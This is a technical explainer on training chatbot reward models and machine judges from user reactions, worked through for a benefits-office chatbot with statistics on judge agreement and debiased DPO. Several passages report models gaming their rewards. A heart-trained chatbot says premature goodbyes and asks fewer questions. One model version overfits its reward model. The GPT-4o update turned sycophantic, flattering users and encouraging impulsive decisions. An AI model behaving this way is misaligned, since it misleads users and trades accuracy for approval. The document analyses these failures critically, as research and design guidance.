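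In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read chatbot answers, and used webcams to track their eyes. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, a benefits office could not reasonably ask clients to switch on their webcams.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to get more hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, but Meta had enough traffic to build a dataset of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts.

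Users give a heart to a single answer, so there is no rejected answer to compare it with. The reward model therefore estimates the probability $p$ that an answer will get a heart. Its loss is $-\log p$ if the answer got one and $-\log(1-p)$ if it didn't. For example, if the model predicts 0.2, the loss is 1.61 with a heart and 0.22 without.

A reward model trained on only one answer from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. The gap was wider with less data and became marginal above 100,000 examples, so a small service would lose more accuracy than Meta did by training without pairs.

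The heart model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. Han and colleagues then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in live tests, with at least a million prompts for each:

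| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means roughly 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness fell modestly. If the scores follow the usual Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

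The strongest version also learned to say affectionate goodbyes, sometimes several turns in a row, before people had finished talking. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many answers with a question. A benefits chatbot trained this way might stop asking how many people live in the household.

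The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. This would be a serious problem for the benefits office, because a client is unlikely to send a heart when correctly told that a new job will end their housing support, but might well send one when wrongly told that nothing will change.

### Twenty hearts a month

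At Meta's rate, the benefits chatbot's 20,000 monthly answers would receive about 20 hearts. Collecting 100,000 hearts would take more than 400 years. Even 1,000 would take over four years, and by then the chatbot and the benefit rules would have changed.

The office couldn't reliably measure an improvement in hearts either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% rise, it would need about 230,000 answers from each of the two versions, which is nearly two years of traffic.

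Asking "Did this answer your question?" should bring in more reactions than waiting for clients to leave hearts. If 5% of answers got a reply, the office would collect 1,000 replies a month. That is still a slow way to gather training data for a reward model, and clients who are very pleased or very angry may be more likely to reply.

### Why Meta kept trained annotators

Meta has far more user reactions than any small service, yet in another project it relied mainly on paid annotators. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared answers, and a reward model based on their choices supplied the main reward. The researchers also trained models to predict user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether someone continued the conversation within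 ten minutes.

They decided against using these signals directly in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the signal favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by activity. A reward model could score well by recognising a romantic role-play, for example, without judging the quality of the answer.
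- The reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer.

Nie and colleagues used only two signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, in the final process. These helped rank candidate answers for the model to imitate, an approach that optimizes for a flawed signal much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

After the public launch, seven of eight new versions did better than the existing one in week-long live tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbot, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much those users engaged. One version, V12, gained almost nothing in breadth and lost 2.9% in depth, even though the reward model scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of user traffic. On internal testers' traffic, V12's win rate was only 43.7%. The researchers concluded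 that V12 had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning.

These tests measure engagement, and the annotators chose the more engaging answer. An early version scored below Meta's ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama on all eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. That may be acceptable for an entertaining character. But at the benefits office, longer conversations could be a bad sign, because a client who gets a clear answer can leave after one message.

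### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the new reward alone.

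OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

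OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. The user test for GPT‑4o relied on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so it was circular in the same way as scoring a chatbot with the judge that trained it.

### How much feedback is in follow-up messages?

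People often react in words, by repeating a question, correcting a mistake or asking for something the chatbot left out. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found such feedback in 77 of 223 conversations. Only 9 of the 101 instances were positive, presumably because users correct a chatbot to get a better answer and have less reason to thank it.

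Early attempts to find this feedback automatically were unreliable. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the same conversations, 58 of the 134 passages it flagged were correct. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o mini and tested it on 109 fully labelled conversations. The model still found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

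Newer models seem better at this. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers checked a sample and found the negative and positive labels mostly accurate. If half of the benefits chatbot's answers got a follow-up and 17% of those were complaints, the office would get about 1,700 complaints a month.

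A program can identify a complaint correctly and still learn the wrong lesson from it, because some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Liu, Zhang and Choi also found people praising chatbots for harmful answers.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labels from users' follow-ups, after correcting the 572 labels (0.3%) that came from complaints about justified refusals. With those corrections, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, compared with only 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the corrections reduced its accuracy at scoring a helpful answer higher from 97.0% to 72.0%. The office would need a similar check for clients who object to correct but unwelcome answers, and that check could also overcorrect.

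Feedback from follow-ups can still produce a competitive reward model. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, however, the model trained on follow-ups scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. With the same amount of data, reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many users.

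### Training on what users write next

A deployment can use a complaint by having the chatbot rewrite its answer with the complaint in view, then training it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and conversations from 1,268 users. Training raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by OpenAI's o3.

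Most of this gain didn't depend on the complaints, since the win rate still reached 46.3% when the model wrote new answers without them. The method also relied on a conventional reward model to discard bad rewrites. In another comparison, removing that filter cut the gain from 23.4 points to 2.5. A small service would therefore still need a reward model or judge.

Liu, Zhang and Choi asked a stronger model to write the new answers and trained smaller models to imitate them, with mixed results. For Vicuna 7B, showing the stronger model the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the untrained model's 26.0. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

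Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoided both labels and rewrites. They measured how the chatbot's own probabilities change once it has seen the user's next message:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the chatbot gives the $i$th token of its answer, given the conversation and the answer so far, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives the same token when its input also includes the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

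In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The chatbot says yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of a word in the explanation from 0.5 to 0.05, $A_i$ for that word is log 0.05 − log 0.5, or about −2.3, so training discourages it. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

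The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 follow-ups. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. These conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for feedback. When the model was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were about half as large and the score for mathematics and coding fell slightly.

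If half of its answers got a follow-up, the benefits office could collect 50,000 follow-ups in five months. This makes them a far more realistic source of training data than hearts, but gains of one or two points may not justify the effort. The method also can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the chatbot towards unsafe behaviour, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge.

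### Consent and confidentiality

Large companies often rely on terms of service for permission to use conversations. Meta analysed de-identified data for its heart study under such terms. For *CharacterFlywheel*, it used automatic checks to remove identifying details before annotation and training. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their conversations. Clients of a benefits service have less freedom to refuse, because they may need the service to get help.

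The rules on training a chatbot with users' messages depend on the country and the kind of data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as it stood in 2025, permission to use a client's message to answer them doesn't automatically cover training. An office that wants to train on the message has to show that training is compatible with the original purpose or find a separate legal basis. Training on health information generally also requires explicit consent or a specific exception.

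Consent must also be freely given, which is hard for a public office to show when clients depend on it for money. Clients can withdraw consent later, but removing one conversation's influence from a trained model is difficult. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but deleting a name may not make a message anonymous. In a small town, a message about a bus driver with triplets and a recent kidney transplant could identify the driver.

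US federal rules limit the use of Medicaid and food-assistance clients' information mainly to running those programmes. The office's lawyers would have to decide whether training a chatbot qualifies. They would also have to decide whether sharing conversations with outside raters or judge-model providers does.

A cautious office could ask users for permission to train on their conversations separately from permission to use the service, and explain that refusing won't affect their benefits. Pressing a thumbs-down shouldn't count as consent to share the whole conversation. The office could also count reactions by topic without storing messages, although the counts would show only where problems occur.

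Caseworkers could also write invented examples based on the chatbot's real mistakes. If the chatbot didn't ask a parent about household size, a caseworker could write a new question that would trigger the same mistake but with a different family, job and income. The training data would then cover the mistake without including the client's message.

### Finding failures to label

A few hundred reactions can be useful if the office uses them to choose which answers people should examine. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes this approach for an internal assistant at Nvidia with about 800 users a week. The assistant had collected 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were thumbs-downs. Among the thumbs-downs, the team found 26 cases in which the assistant had sent a question to the wrong specialist component. A question about vacation days in Canada, for example, went to the component for holidays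 instead of the one for company policies.

Many such faults can be fixed without preference training. If the benefits chatbot looks up the wrong rule, correcting the search should help more than teaching it to phrase its answer better. But sorting the complaints takes work. At Nvidia, the two kinds of error the team focused on accounted for less than 9% of the thumbs-downs.

Thumbs-downs can help caseworkers find serious mistakes with much less reading. Suppose 5% of all answers contain a serious mistake, but 40% of answers with a thumbs-down do. Caseworkers would find about five mistakes by reading 100 random answers and about 40 by reading 100 with a thumbs-down. They could then write better versions of the flawed answers, add criteria to the rubrics or label new pairs that test the same weakness.

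Users' prompts are also useful, even when nobody reacts to the answers. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's users and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The first model's engagement depth was 10.6% higher. This is again a measure of engagement, but it suggests that recent prompts are better for training than older ones.

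The office can't use the error rate among complaints as its overall error rate, because a client who is confidently told the wrong income limit has no reason to press thumbs-down until the next payment fails to arrive. The office also needs to read some answers that nobody complained about.

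## How can a small team tell whether a machine judge agrees with its users?

A team can check a judge by having people label a few hundred random pairs of answers and counting how often the judge makes the same choices. To interpret the result, the team also needs to know how often people agree with each other, and how the judge does on each language and type of question.

### Building the check set

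The benefits office could start with a random sample of last month's questions, not only those that led to complaints. The current chatbot should write two answers to each question, because the judge will label pairs like these in training. A service that hasn't launched has to use invented questions and repeat the check once real ones arrive.

At least two qualified people then label every pair separately, with the answers in random order. The office could ask caseworkers which answer gets the rules right and ask clients which one is clearer. The 400 caseworker labels in the earlier budget would cover 200 pairs at two per pair.

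Nobody should see the judge's choice before labelling, because it can influence their labels, as described earlier. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, people who saw a model's suggestions failed simple comprehension questions about as often as everyone else, so those questions won't reveal this influence. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, showed people the model's output only after they had judged for themselves. An expert then reviewed the disagreements, and in several cases the model had detected something the people had missed. The office could do the same, as long as it calculates agreement from the original labels.

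The office should also keep these pairs out of training and not use them to write the judge's prompt. Suppose it tries ten prompts that all have a true agreement rate of 75%. On 200 pairs, the best one would score nearly 80% by luck if the prompts' errors were unrelated, and somewhat less if they tended to fail on the same pairs. A separate set of about 50 pairs is enough for trying out prompts.

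### How precise is an agreement rate?

The usual 95% interval for an agreement rate is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the judge agrees with a caseworker on 78% of 200 pairs, the result is uncertain by about 5.7 points either way. With 1,000 pairs, the uncertainty falls to about 2.6 points.

This formula understates uncertainty in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 items and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a judge gets everything right, since 20 matches out of 20 would give 100% with no uncertainty. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

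Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent. The office learns less from five pairs in one client's conversation than from five pairs from five different clients, so it should take only one pair per client.

### Correcting for chance

Two labellers can agree often without either of them having looked at the answers. Cohen's kappa, which appeared earlier in comparisons of judges across languages, corrects for this:

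$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both labellers chose at random but kept their usual proportions of each label. When the answers are in random order, $p_e$ is about 50%, so an agreement rate of 78% gives a kappa of 0.28/0.50, or 0.56.

The correction matters more for yes-or-no checks. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's answers give the correct income limit. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the caseworkers 90% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 90%, so its kappa is zero.

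### What counts as a good score?

Even an ideal judge wouldn't always agree with people, because people don't always agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair of answers, most caseworkers would prefer the same one, and each caseworker independently picks it 85% of the time. Two caseworkers will then agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with each caseworker 85% of the time.

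If the office's caseworkers agree with each other on about 75% of pairs, a judge that also agrees with them on 75% is doing as well as another caseworker. The best possible score would be about 85% if all pairs were equally hard, but it is probably lower because some are harder than others.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a case where the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. On 58 items, the average kappa between people was 0.29, while the model's kappa with them was 0.44. A kappa of 0.44 would seem low if compared with a perfect score of 1.

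### How an average can hide a failing group

Suppose the judge agrees with the caseworkers on 78% of a random sample of 200 pairs. The office then splits the result by language and by whether the client asked about eligibility:

| Group | Pairs | Agreement rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, other questions | 120 | 90% | 83–94% |
| English, eligibility | 40 | 65% | 50–78% |
| Second language, other questions | 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
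| Second language, eligibility | 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| All | 200 | 78% | 72–83% |

The judge does well on ordinary English questions, which make up most of the sample. But only ten pairs cover eligibility questions in the second language, where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their housing support. That is too few to tell whether the judge does worse than a coin toss on these questions or nearly as well as it does overall.

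Estimating a group's agreement rate to within 10 points either way takes about 66 pairs if the rate is near 78%, and about 96 if it is near 50%. The office could plan on 100 pairs per group. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

A random sample would have to be very large to include 100 pairs from the smallest group, so the office should sample each group separately. It can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group by its share of real questions. Four groups of 100 pairs, with two labels each, would cost $3,600 at the earlier price of $4.50 a label. Half of those pairs are in the second language, so two bilingual employees would each need 20 hours to label them.

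The office should also compare the judge with people within each group. If caseworkers also agree with each other on only 65% of English eligibility questions, the problem may be an unclear rule or hard questions.

A team cannot safely use the judge's own confidence to find the groups where the judge is weak. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model is always wrong about a group it is confident about and always right about another it is unsure about.

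### Can the judge replace a rater?

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a pass-or-fail test for comparing a machine judge with people. At least three people label the same items, and the judge passes if it matches the group about as well as each member does.

Suppose caseworkers A, B and C label 100 pairs. For each pair, the test counts how many of B and C agree with A, and how many agree with the judge. Whichever of A and the judge has more agreement gets a point, and both get one if they tie. If A finishes with 85 points and the judge with 80, the judge trails by 5 percentage points.

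The test allows the judge to trail by a set margin because machine labels are much cheaper. In this example, the gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the office can be confident that it is under 20 points but not under 10. The judge would therefore beat A with a 20-point margin but not with a 10-point one. The office repeats the test for B and C, correcting for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

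Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowdworkers, because expert labels cost the most. This gives a judge the most leeway in expert work, where its mistakes may do the most harm. They also allow a different margin based on the harm mistakes would do, so the benefits office could justify 10 points.

Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough, though a 10-point margin may require 100 to 150. With three caseworkers, 100 pairs would cost the office $1,350.

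None of the six 2024 models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on experts' comparisons of chatbot conversations, even when given a 20-point margin. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash beat all three graduate students on 50 comparisons of written descriptions when given a 15-point margin.

A judge can also pass by always giving the most common label. Experts rating the consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave it about as often and passed, although its scores across all the qualities rated barely correlated with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rarer labels more weight, and they recommend testing each quality separately.

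In many offices, no three people have time to label all the same pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test that needs three labels per item but lets them come from different people. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for larger groups.

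The judge passes if adding its labels increases disagreement by less than 10% (the default limit) in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and must rise by less than 0.06, so alpha has to stay above 0.34.

About 100 items are often enough, but more are needed when there are only two possible labels. In simulations with 200 items, judges that were better than people passed 82% of the time with two labels and at least 98% of the time with four or more. For A-or-B choices, the office should therefore plan on at least 200 pairs and 600 labels, which would cost $2,700.

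Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each model, 47% of the model-dataset combinations passed, and the result depended more on the task than on the model. Every model they tried passed on restaurant star ratings, and none passed on ratings of persuasiveness. On a set of safety ratings, four models passed against all the raters together, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

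A pass means little if people hardly agree with each other. In simulations where human agreement was close to chance, a judge that chose labels at random passed most of the time. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. For two-way choices in random order, that means people agree on about 60% of pairs. The emotional-intelligence raters described earlier, who averaged 57.6%, would fall just short. The test also cannot detect mistakes that people and the judge share.

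The office may have only one person who can fully check answers in the second language. Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that expert's labels as correct and testing whether the judge matches those labels better than other people do. The office could compare the judge with speakers of the language who don't work in benefits. Because any judge looks good next to weak raters, the office would have to state how little these speakers know about the rules.

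### When to repeat the check

A result applies to one judge, one chatbot, one set of rules and one group of users. When any of these changes, the office has to repeat part of the work:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Run the new judge on the existing pairs, with no new human labels |
| The chatbot | Label pairs of its new answers |
| The benefit rules | Relabel the pairs that the new rules affect |
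| The users | Sample and label some of the new users' questions |

If the office reuses the same pairs to choose between many judges, it will eventually pick one that scored well by chance, so it should add new pairs from time to time.

There is some evidence that a judge's approval for use with one chatbot doesn't carry over to another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model produced a much worse policy when the two were built on different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. A general-purpose judge may be less sensitive to these differences than a reward model.

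### Why agreement doesn't guarantee good training

The check set contains only answers that the chatbot already gives, so it can miss a rare flaw that training then makes more common, like the empty phrase in the earlier example.

More accurate reward models also don't reliably train better chatbots. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the paper's test trained about equally good policies, as long as they matched the policy.

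Agreement also doesn't measure how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another. Two judges could rank every pair the same way, with one scoring the better answer 0.01 higher and the other scoring it one point higher. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy under the first judge would multiply the odds of the better answer by only 1.1. Under the second, it would multiply them by about 22,000, as with the empty phrase. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore treats the spread of a reward model's scores as a separate property from its accuracy, and measures accuracy on the policy's own answers as well as on other models'.

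After each round of training, the office could have the old and new chatbots answer the same 100 fresh questions, then have both the caseworkers and the judge pick the better answer to each. If the judge picks the new chatbot's answer 70% of the time and the caseworkers only 50%, the judge is overrating something that training changed, even if the judge passed every earlier check.

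## How can a few human labels correct many machine labels?

A team that has both human and machine labels can train on all of them together. Lee and colleagues tried this with their Reddit summaries. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Adding the machine labels brought no measurable improvement, although the project already had plenty of human labels and may not have needed more.

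When a small team combines its few human labels with many machine labels, the human labels have little effect. Giving them extra weight helps only partly. If the machine judge overrates the new chatbot by 5 points and the human labels get half the total weight, the result is still 2.5 points too high. It is also noisier because it depends heavily on a few labels. It is more useful to have people label some of the same pairs as the judge, so the team can see how the judge errs.

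### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose the benefits office wants to know how often caseworkers would prefer its new chatbot to the old one. The judge compares the two chatbots on $N$ questions, and caseworkers do the same on a random $n$ of them. Let $j_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new answer to question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the caseworker's choice in the same form. The corrected win rate is

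$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (j_i - h_i)$$

The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second is how much the judge overrates the new chatbot on the questions that caseworkers also labelled. On average, the second term equals the judge's bias, so subtracting it gives the caseworkers' win rate, however biased the judge is.

For example, the judge might prefer the new chatbot on 62% of 20,000 questions. On the 100 questions that caseworkers also labelled, the judge prefers it 60 times and the caseworkers 52 times. The judge overrates it by 8 points on those 100 questions, so we subtract 8 from 62 to get a corrected win rate of 54%.

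Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Xia and colleagues trace it to survey sampling, where researchers in the 1970s were combining easily obtained predictions with a small corrected sample.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise of its own, because it rests on only $n$ human labels. When $N$ is very large, nearly all the remaining variance comes from the second term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(j-h)}{n}$$

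If the judge and the caseworkers agree on 80% of questions and the judge has no net bias, $j-h$ is 0 for 80% of questions, 1 for 10% and −1 for 10%, so its variance is 0.20. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%, so 100 human labels with the correction are as precise as 125 without it (100 × 0.25/0.20).

A team can do better by trusting the judge only partly:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i\right)$$

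This estimator is the same as the previous one when $\lambda$ is 1, and uses only the human labels when $\lambda$ is 0. When both sets of labels are balanced, the best $\lambda$ is the correlation between them, which is twice the agreement rate, minus one. At 80% agreement, $\lambda$ should be 0.6. The variance then falls to 0.25 × (1 − 0.6²)/$n$, so the 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 156 would without the judge.

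| Agreement between judge and people | Value of 100 human labels, $\lambda = 1$ | Value with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63 | 104 |
| 75% | 100 | 133 |
| 80% | 125 | 156 |
| 85% | 167 | 196 |
| 95% | 500 | 526 |

With a weak judge, the full correction is worse than ignoring the machine labels. Even with a good judge, the gains are modest. In the earlier example of caseworkers who each pick the majority's answer 85% of the time, a judge that always picked the majority's answer would only double the value of their labels. The gains are large at 95% agreement, which a judge can reach on factual checks but hardly on matters of taste, where people don't agree with each other that often.

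In the example above, if the judge and caseworkers disagreed on 20 of the 100 questions, the corrected win rate of 54% is uncertain by nearly 9 points either way, so the new chatbot could still be worse than the old one. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points would take about 300 caseworker labels with the judge, or about 380 without it.

### Correcting the training loss

To correct training as well as a win rate, Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss, in a method they call debiased direct preference optimization (DB-DPO). The judge labels a large pool of $N$ pairs and also the $n$ pairs that people have labelled. The loss is then

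$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\text{judge}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\big[\ell_k(\text{judge}) - \ell_k(\text{human})\big]$$

Here $\ell_i(\text{judge})$ is the ordinary DPO loss for pair $i$ with the judge's label, and $\ell_k(\text{human})$ is the loss for pair $k$ with the human label. The first sum covers the judge's pool and the second covers the human-labelled pairs. The weight $w_k$ is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same source.

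The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, and otherwise equals the gap between the two answers' values of $s_\theta$, the quantity that DPO uses in place of a reward. If the person's choice has an $s_\theta$ of 0.2 and the judge's choice −0.1, the loss is 0.55 with the human label and 0.85 with the judge's, a difference of 0.30. Minimizing the corrected loss therefore widens the gap in favour of the person's choice on every disputed pair.

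In ordinary DPO, the pressure on a pair fades once the policy clearly prefers the right answer. A drawback of the corrected loss is that the pressure on disputed pairs never fades, so a policy that trains for too long could memorise a few dozen of them. Xia and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data.

The weights matter when the human labels come from a different source, such as an old public dataset. They give more weight to pairs that are more typical of the current chatbot's answers than of the old dataset. Xia and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, and limited them to between 0.8 and 1.25. On summaries, this raised the win rate by about half a point, which is within the margin of error. The benefits office can avoid the problem by having caseworkers label a random sample of the judge's pairs.

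For the test on summaries, Xia and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the judge and gave it a severe bias, so that it always chose the longer summary if the two differed by more than 4.5 words. Its choices matched the target labels, which they treated as correct, only 63% of the time. They then varied how many of the 14,764 prompts had a target label. The table gives win rates against reference summaries, as judged by two evaluators. Each rate is uncertain by just over a percentage point.

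| Target labels | Plain mixing, Claude Haiku 5.5 | DB-DPO, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Plain mixing, GPT-6 Luna | DB-DPO, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 740) | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% (about 1,480) | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% (about 2,950) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% (about 4,430) | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

With target labels for every prompt, ordinary DPO reached 81.6% according to Haiku and 77.2% according to Luna.

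None of the target labels came directly from people. Haiku supplied them for summaries and a chat task, and a sentiment classifier supplied them for a film review task. Haiku was also one of the two evaluators, so the figures from the other, Luna, are a fairer test. In Luna's evaluations, 740 target labels gave no clear advantage over plain mixing, while 1,480 gave an advantage of about two points. A model's labels are probably more consistent than those of several caseworkers, so it would take more of the caseworkers' labels to get the same effect. The results don't include a policy trained on the 740 target labels alone, so it isn't clear whether the judge's labels helped at that level.

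A better judge would help a lot. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the term for the human labels depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of labels. Cutting disagreement from 20% to 5% therefore shrinks that term as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

They also tested a method that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference's. This takes more computation because it needs new answers and new judgements at every training step. The results were erratic. With 30% of the target labels, the basic version had a win rate of 63.5% according to Luna, below the 68.8% for plain mixing with the equivalent uncorrected method. A version that added a separate term for the human labels did better.

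### The same correction for image models

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate pictures, where human labels are also scarce. The judge, a model that can compare images, favoured pictures with a consistent style, while people cared more about whether the pictures looked like photographs.

Pham and colleagues rewrite the corrected loss as ordinary training with altered labels, which makes it easier to see what the correction does. If the judge's label for a pair is $g$ and the person's is $z$, the new label is

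$$g + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - g)$$

where $n_l$ pairs have a human label and $n_u$ don't. When the judge was right, $z - g$ is zero and nothing changes. Suppose people label a quarter of the pairs, and on one of them the judge gave 0 where the person gave 1. The new label is 4, instead of 1. Roughly speaking, the mistake that someone caught also stands in for three similar mistakes that nobody checked.

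If the office labelled 1,000 of 20,000 pairs, each machine mistake it caught would count 20 times, and so would each careless label by a caseworker. The correction therefore gets noisier as human labels get scarcer, though it stays unbiased.

The proof requires that the judge didn't learn from the labels used to correct it. A judge that learned from those labels will match them unusually well, so the measured error shrinks towards zero while the errors on other pairs remain. The office therefore can't use the same caseworker's label both as a worked example in the judge's prompt and as part of the correction.

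With human labels for 25% of pairs, the corrected training worked nearly as well as training with human labels for every pair. The correction helped most when the judge's preferences differed most from people's. A quarter is still a large share, though, and results from pictures are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

### Sending people the doubtful pairs

If the judge is right about most pairs, random checking wastes much of the caseworkers' time. *RLTHF* describes a way to find likely mistakes. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the researchers then calculate the reward gap, which is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other answer.

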